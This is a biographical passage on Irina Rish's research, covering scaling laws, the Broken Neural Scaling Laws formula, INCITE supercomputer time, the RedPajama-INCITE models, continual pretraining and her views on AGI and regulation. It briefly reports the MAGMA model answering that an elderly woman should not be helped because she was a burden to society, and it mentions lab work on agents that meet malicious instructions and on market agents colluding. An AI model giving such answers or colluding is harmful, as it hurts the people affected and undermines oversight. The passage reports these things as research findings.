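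In Montreal, Rish and Riemer reviewed the wider field with Khimya Khetarpal and Doina Precup of McGill in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020). The review covered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. They argued that it suits the study of continual learning because the program already interacts with an environment that may change. They classified problems by which parts of the environment change, such as its rewards or the available actions, and by what drives the change. They also questioned whether a continual learner must stay good at everything, since someone who learned tennis as a child may play badly decades later without practice. Adapting quickly and building on old skills matter too, they argued. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the review in 2022.

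### The turn to scaling

By then Rish had become interested in a different route to broad AI, which was to train very large networks once on huge and varied data. Such networks, including OpenAI's language model GPT-3, could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and did so better than smaller versions. In October 2021 her group started a workshop series on neural scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation used. The third workshop was in Saint-Sauveur, Quebec, in June 2022, and the fourth was in New Orleans that December. The eighth was held in December 2025.

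The announcement of *The 4th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) links this work to continual learning. It defines artificial general intelligence as broad AI that adapts quickly to both new and familiar tasks, and so achieves a good trade-off between stability and plasticity. It calls large models' rapid gains in generalisation an important step towards such AI. Rish drew a similar connection in undated slides, *Scaling Laws, Emergent Behaviors, and AI Democratization*, where she listed continual learning among several unsolved problems of generalisation and asked whether scaling might be "one path to solve them all".

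She also taught a course on scaling laws in early 2022, and a seminar series at Mila hosted speakers from OpenAI and the open-source group EleutherAI. In a talk that March, *Towards General and Robust Deep Learning at Scale*, she called for "an empirical science of AI behaviors" that would use scaling laws to compare algorithms. Continual learning remained on her group's agenda, but the CERC-AAI Lab now lists it after large foundation models and scaling laws.

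### Broken Neural Scaling Laws

A scaling law lets researchers test a method on small, cheap models and predict how a large one will do. The usual formula is a power law, which forms a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Real results sometimes depart from that line. A network may make almost no progress at addition until it has enough examples, then improve suddenly. In "double descent", as the model grows, the error falls, rises for a while, and falls again.

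Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. The team was Ethan Caballero, Kshitij Gupta, Rish and David Krueger, and they borrowed the idea from astrophysics, where such curves are common. The formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × … × (1 + (x/dₙ)^(1/fₙ))^(−cₙfₙ)

Its terms are:

- y is the measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is the quantity that grows, such as the number of training examples.
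- a is the level that y approaches as x grows without limit.
- b sets the height of the curve.
- c₀ is the steepness of the first segment on the logarithmic plot.
- n is the number of breaks, the points where one segment gives way to the next. With no breaks, only the ordinary power law a + b x^(−c₀) is left.
- dᵢ is the value of x at break i.
- cᵢ is the change in steepness there. If it is negative enough, the curve turns upwards, as in double descent.
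- fᵢ sets how gradual the break is, and a small value makes it sharp.

For example, a curve might have one break at 10,000 training examples, with a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.4 and f₁ = 0.25. Before the break, ten times as much data cuts the error by about 21%. Well after it, the steepness is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so ten times as much data cuts the error by about 68%.

| Training examples (x) | Error with the break | Error if the first segment continued |
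|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| 10,000 | 0.371 | 0.398 |
| 100,000 | 0.126 | 0.316 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.040 | 0.251 |

An ordinary power law fitted to the first two rows would predict an error of 25% at a million examples, but the true error is 4%.

With enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to existing data proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore fitted it to results from smaller training sets and compared its predictions with held-out results from larger ones. They tested it on an existing benchmark against four earlier formulas, including the ordinary power law. Their formula gave the best predictions on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. The next-best formula gave the best predictions on 10 of the image tasks and two of the language tasks.

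For one large network that learned to classify photographs from ten examples per class, the ordinary power law was off by about 13%, the best competing formula by 3% and the new formula by 0.7%. But on Caltech101, another image collection, the ordinary power law predicted better than the new formula in five of the six tests with one type of network, the MLP-Mixer.

### The break nobody can see coming

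Researchers can use the formula to describe a break, but not to find one well beyond their data. The two curves above agree to three decimal places up to 1,000 examples, so no one could tell them apart using real measurements from that range.

Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. The break came at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if their data included training sets of at least 720 examples, even after averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. They then simulated the curve without noise, as if they had done infinitely many runs, and still needed data from training sets of up to 415 examples. They concluded that performance beyond a sharp break is unpredictable if the break is far enough from the data. This matters most for safety, one of their intended uses, because they most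 wanted to foresee abilities that appear suddenly in larger models.

Later researchers found other weaknesses. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that the formula gives a single curve with no measure of uncertainty. If the last data points are rising, as in the middle of double descent, the formula predicts that the error will rise forever, although in most cases the error eventually falls again. Their method learns from artificial curves with random breaks and gives a range of predictions, but they too judged unexpected breaks in a falling curve too difficult to predict.

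The broken law also did poorly in *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), which proposes a different formula. Bryant and Liu fitted each formula to nine sets of training runs, then used it to predict the runs with the most computation and, separately, those with the most data. The broken law was less accurate than their formula in all 18 comparisons, and in 13 it was also less accurate than the standard Chinchilla law, which has separate terms for model size and data. But the broken law accepts only one variable, so Bryant and Liu had to combine model size, data and computation into a single number. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using the law that way than against its original use, in which one quantity grows at a time.

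It has held up in that original use in at least one other field. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares four formulas and finds that a simple one-break law best describes how error falls with more data, while an ordinary law that levels off better describes the effect of model size.

Rish, Caballero and Krueger, with Priyank Jaini of Google DeepMind, have since extended the formula to several variables in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026). The new law adds terms for overfitting and for settings such as the learning rate, which harm performance when set too high. It predicted results more accurately than the standard multi-variable laws and simplified versions of itself on 14 of 23 image tasks and eight of nine language tasks. Like the 2022 formula, it still needs data from close to each break. Robotics researchers used both laws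 as baselines in *RoboJEPA* (2026), fitting them to models of up to 2 billion parameters and testing the predictions on models of 4 and 8 billion.

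## Open models, public views and present role, 2023 to 2026

To study large models, Rish's group had to train some, and universities rarely had the computers for it. In *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence* (2024), a keynote to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Rish recalled inviting Jared Kaplan, the lead author of a famous 2020 paper on scaling laws, to join an application for time on Frontier. This US government supercomputer has about 40,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Kaplan, who had just co-founded the AI company Anthropic, told her he didn't need them because the company had its own. Most academics had a few GPUs at most, and Rish thought this shortage might be one reason, perhaps subconscious, why so many of them opposed research on scaling.

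### Time on Summit and Frontier

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (adjustable weight) for each token (a word or piece of one). A model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 4.2 × 10²² operations. At 40 trillion operations a second per GPU, that would take roughly 290,000 GPU-hours, or about four years on a server with eight GPUs.

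Physicists had long applied for time on government supercomputers, but according to Rish, AI researchers hardly knew they could. Her group and its partners wrote a proposal in June 2022 for INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, and won an award that November. The award was for 990,000 node-hours on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee (INCITE, 2024). Each Summit node has six GPUs, so this equals 5.94 million GPU-hours, the figure in EleutherAI's *INCITE 2023 Award*, or about 680 GPUs running continuously for a year.

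Rish led the project with co-investigators Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Jenia Jitsev of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Jitsev had also founded LAION, a non-profit for open AI. IBM Research and the Tokyo Institute of Technology were partners from the start. The company Ontocord, Stanford's centre for foundation models and a group at ETH Zurich joined in 2023, according to the lab's *INCITE Project* page. Rish was the only scientist based in Canada among that year's 56 winners. She said the award was a step towards "demonstrating that universities and open source communities can compete in this field", as India Education Diary's *Université de Montréal's Professor bags a big U.S. prize honour* reported.

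The INCITE award covered only Summit, although Rish's site also connects the project with Frontier. The group received Frontier time separately and had some by April 2024, along with a further allocation on Summit. That year the U.S. Department of Energy also awarded 710,000 node-hours on Frontier through its ALCC programme, according to its *ALCC 2024 2025 Factsheets*. Jens Glaser of Oak Ridge led that project, with Rish as co-investigator. They proposed to train image models on a wide range of pictures, then adapt them to brain scans and to neutron diffraction, which reveals the structure of molecules. The models were to keep learning as new data arrived. Rish's site mentions several ALCC awards.

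### The open models

The first models, RedPajama-INCITE-3B and RedPajama-INCITE-7B, came out in May 2023. They have 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the team trained each on a trillion tokens of text from RedPajama, an open dataset whose paper Rish co-authored. She built the models with Dan Fu and Ce Zhang of the company Together, Huu Nguyen of Ontocord, and Quentin Anthony of EleutherAI and Mila. Others then fine-tuned them to chat and follow instructions.

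According to CERC-AAI Lab's *Projects*, the smaller model was the best of its size, and after fine-tuning it was competitive with Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. The larger model, also after fine-tuning, was the best in its class when it was released. Rish said in her keynote that it had been state of the art "for a week". The more lasting result is that a public collection of text and a government computer were enough to make a competitive model. Users downloaded each model thousands of times a month, and developers got them running on iPhones.

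The group next worked on models for other kinds of data. The Robin models take an image and text as input and respond in text. Each combines an existing language model with an encoder that turns images into numbers, and the team compared many such pairs. Lag-Llama, released in February 2024, forecasts time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals. The lab describes it as the first open-source foundation model for that purpose. Its author list begins with Kashif Rasul and Arjun Ashok and includes Alexandre Drouin and Nicolas Chapados.

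Rish worked on making models smaller with Tejas Vaidhya and Ayush Kaushal at Nolano.ai, a startup she co-founded. Nolano also made Hi-NOLIN, which the lab calls the first Hindi-English large language model. Her publications on compression include *Spectra*, which compares language models that store their weights at different precisions. Models usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a ternary model limits each weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would then shrink from 14 gigabytes to about 1.4, small enough for a phone.

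### Adding new data to an old model

After RedPajama-INCITE, Rish decided that open-source groups should build on each other's models instead of training every one from scratch. Her example was Gato, a Google DeepMind model that could play games, describe images and control a robot. Its developers had mixed all the data before training, so anyone who wanted to add another game or language might have to mix the data and train again. Her group wanted to continue training the existing model instead. Rish had worked on this method, called continual learning, since her time at IBM, but it now involved hundreds of billions of tokens.

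Adam Ibrahim, Benjamin Thérien and Kshitij Gupta worked on the problem with Rish, Anthony, Mats Richter, Eugene Belilovsky and Timothée Lesort. They presented early results at a workshop in 2023 and a full paper, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, in 2024.

The main difficulty is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In a typical run it climbs quickly to a maximum, which researchers call warming up, and then falls slowly. A common formula for the fall is

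η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

where t is the number of steps since the peak, T is the number of steps the fall lasts, and η_max and η_min are the highest and lowest rates. Suppose that the rate falls from 0.0003 to 0.00003. At the halfway point it is 0.000165, and by the end the steps are a tenth of their largest size. Those small steps let the model settle, but they also leave it slow to absorb anything new. Raising the rate lets it learn the new data, at the risk of overwriting what it knew.

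The team's recipe has these steps:

1. Start from the finished model instead of from random weights.
2. Raise the learning rate again ("re-warming").
3. Lower it gradually while training on the new data.
4. Mix some of the old data into the new, so that the model keeps practising what it has learned.

The fourth step is replay, as in Meta-Experience Replay, but on a far larger scale. The old data were 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of English text made by EleutherAI, and the new data were 300 billion tokens from SlimPajama, another collection. The team tested models of 410 million and 9 billion parameters. At the larger size, they trained one model on the Pile, one on SlimPajama, and one on a mixture of both to show what retraining from scratch on all the data would give.

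The lab reported that re-warming the learning rate and then lowering it improved performance on the new data while keeping forgetting low. Earlier training also helped the model with the new data, enough that it could outperform a model trained directly on that data. The 2024 paper's main finding is that re-warming the rate, lowering it again and using replay together match full retraining.

The saving grows with every update. Retraining on both collections takes 600 billion tokens, while continuing from the first takes 300 billion plus whatever is replayed. If a developer adds three more collections of the same size and retrains each time, the five runs use 300 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 4,500 billion tokens. Continuing each time uses 1,500 billion plus replay. But the Pile and SlimPajama are both large and mostly English, so success with them is weaker evidence that continuing would work when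 the language or subject changes.

### Interference inside a single dataset

*Language model scaling laws and zero-sum learning*, a publication listed on Mila's profile of Rish, finds a related conflict in ordinary training, where the data doesn't change. A language model's error falls quickly at first, then abruptly begins to fall more slowly. On logarithmic axes, the curve looks like two straight lines, much like the broken scaling laws. Larger models do better because their error is already lower when the slowdown comes and falls faster afterwards.

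Rish and her co-authors suggest that the slowdown comes from tokens whose gradients push the weights in opposite directions. Suppose one token's gradient is (1, 2) and another's is (1, −2). Their sum is (2, 0), so a step based on both leaves the second weight unchanged. If the gradients were (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the sum would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair. Both pairs have negative dot products (−3 and −5), which is how Riemer and colleagues had defined interference between tasks. The team calls the effect zero-sum learning, because the model cannot improve on one token without getting worse on another. They found strong evidence that it occurs, and unexpected results that pointed to other factors contributing to it.

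The Autonomous AI Lab still studies how models can adapt to changing data without forgetting what they have already learned. In *GitChameleon*, Rish and colleagues tested whether code-writing models can switch between versions of the same software. Another project makes forecasts from written context as well as past figures. The lab is also developing defences for AI agents that encounter malicious instructions while they work, and studying the risk that autonomous agents making market decisions will collude.

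Rish has also returned to brain data. *Introducing Brain Foundation Models*, written with Hena Ghonia, Md Rifat Arefin and others, describes a model trained on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Recordings are expensive, and hospitals make them with different equipment and numbers of channels. The team hopes that one model trained on many sets of recordings can serve as a starting point for many tasks, and reports that theirs generates EEG signals more accurately than other models.

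### What general AI is for

Rish has called artificial general intelligence (AGI) the long-standing "holy grail" of her field, but she told Brain Inspired in December 2021 that it was not her final goal. She thinks of AI as "augmented" rather than artificial intelligence, and building a general machine for its own sake never motivated her. She said, half jokingly, that one use for AGI would be to master all the disciplines, which no single person can do, and explain them to us.

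She used "general" to mean versatile, able to do at least nearly everything that people can. In her 2024 keynote she added, following OpenAI, that such a system should be autonomous and perform economically useful tasks. It doesn't have to beat the world champion at chess or Go, but it should be able to learn both games, learn the violin and go out to buy groceries. Her definition leaves out consciousness, which some people consider essential.

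She also thinks AI researchers should learn from older studies of the mind, including philosophy and Buddhism, which she described as an empirical science of how the mind works. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist and neuroscientist, disagreed with her on a conference panel. According to the podcast's host, he considered philosophy useless. Rish thought she and Ganguli meant different things by "philosophy", and doubted that he would object to learning from any field that studies the mind.

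### Scale and its limits

On scaling, Rish likes to cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. She gave the example of image recognition, where convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about vision and do better when data are scarce. Vision transformers have fewer such assumptions and overtake them when data are plentiful. She compared this to Bayesian statistics, where a good prior belief helps most when there is little evidence. She therefore wants researchers to compare methods by how they improve with scale, rather than by one score on one dataset.

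But she doesn't think that scale is enough. In the same keynote she pointed out that elephants and whales may have more neurons than people, so how a brain grows must also matter. She also emphasised that a brain is always active, even in sleep, while a language model is idle until it receives input. She took another idea from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who links intelligence to living things' need to keep their bodies in balance. On this view, a system that cannot be hurt or die has no reason to become intelligent. Rish offered this as a hypothesis that AI researchers might explore.

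In *AI & Scale* (2025), a talk at the Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend in Puerto Rico, she put more weight on efficiency. She went from the early scaling laws to Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data, and then to models such as OpenAI's o1, which compute for longer before they answer. She discussed why the field might have to move beyond transformers, the standard design for language models, to systems that are constantly active like the brain.

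### Safety and the pace of progress

The 2022 INCITE proposal already included safety among its aims, and that October Rish gave an interview titled *AGI, Scaling, Alignment*. Alignment means making AI systems act in keeping with human values. In *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, a December 2023 workshop talk published by the safety organisation FAR.ai, she recalled that when her research programme began, people were excited about building AGI as soon as possible and talked much less about safety. She called herself "more like a techno-optimist" and argued that researchers should work on safety and capabilities together.

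In her own safety work, Rish mainly tries to predict how models will behave. Researchers without access to a model's training can fit scaling laws to its results, while those with access can look for warning signs. Her group trained small networks on arithmetic and found rapid oscillations in the error of every run that later jumped to perfect accuracy, but in none of the others. Such a signal might reveal some of the sudden changes that scaling laws miss. In 2024 Rish described the work as purely empirical and still in progress. The pattern may not hold for large language models.

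In *LLMs and Personalities*, the group also gave personality questionnaires to language models of different sizes. Reordering the questions substantially changed the answers, which makes it doubtful that a model has a stable personality. Larger models were more consistent, and when told to act as an assistant they gave more socially desirable answers. With less conventional roles the results were unpredictable, so a trend measured in the assistant role is a poor guide to how the same model will behave in another role.

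Rish had seen a cruder failure in MAGMA, an early model for images and text. When the model was shown a picture of an old woman crossing a road and asked whether to help her, its answer was no, on the grounds that she was a burden to society. Rish said in 2024 that her group's newer model no longer did this. She proposed training such models on human feedback and wanted to know whether larger ones need fewer examples to learn good behaviour.

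When Rish teaches alignment, students always ask whose values she means. She answers with an analogy to a problem in machine learning. A network trained on photographs of cows in green fields may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, because it has learned to recognise the grass instead of the animal. One remedy, invariant risk minimisation, trains the network on data from several settings and favours features that predict equally well in all of them. Rish suggested that the philosopher Derek Parfit was doing something similar when he tried to show that the main ethical theories converge. She added that the problem might have no solution. The analogy is also incomplete, because a feature can be tested against the photographs' correct labels, while there is no agreed set of correct moral answers.

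In 2023, Rish said she did not think current networks were likely to do much on their own initiative, because they lack the brain's constant activity. She called this "just an opinion". Her view applies better to a model that runs only when prompted than to an AI agent, whose software calls the model repeatedly until a task is finished.

On regulation, Rish sided in 2024 with the AI Optimists, an online community that formed in response to calls to halt AI development. She named Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope as its founders and most active members. The group wants people to be free to use AI and contribute to it without overly strict rules. In both talks Rish cited "The Gentle Seduction", a science fiction story by Marc Stiegler in which some civilisations perish through carelessness, others perish through fear of progress, and only those that advance cautiously but without fear survive.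 She saw danger in both completely uncontrolled development and too much control, though the principle of caution without fear is too general to determine which rules would be too strict.

Rish's support for open models comes from the same concern for access. When a listener asked whether ordinary people could pool their GPUs instead of relying on large data centres, she replied that standard training has to pass errors back through the whole model, which is impractical over slow connections. She suggested trying a mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into partly separate sections. Hospitals have a similar problem because they often cannot send patients' data to a central computer.

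### Posts in December 2026

Rish is now a full professor at Université de Montréal, where she heads the Autonomous AI Lab. She is also a core member of Mila. In 2024 she said her group had more than 40 students, postdoctoral researchers, interns and collaborators. She holds the Canada CIFAR AI Chair and the Canada Excellence Research Chair. The latter ends in 2027, and she has not said on her site what will follow it.

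She advises three companies: 42.com on foundation models for finance, Nolano.ai on efficient models for time series, and MUUTAA on AI for healthcare supply chains. Mila's profile still describes her as Nolano's chief scientific officer, but her own site now lists her only as an adviser.

Her latest paper, *CP-MLPs*, written with Arefin, Farzaneh Heidari and Guillaume Rabusseau, gives a mathematical theory of multilayer perceptron blocks, a basic component of transformers and many other networks. The authors are due to present it on 8 December at the NeurIPS conference in Sydney, according to Mila (2026).
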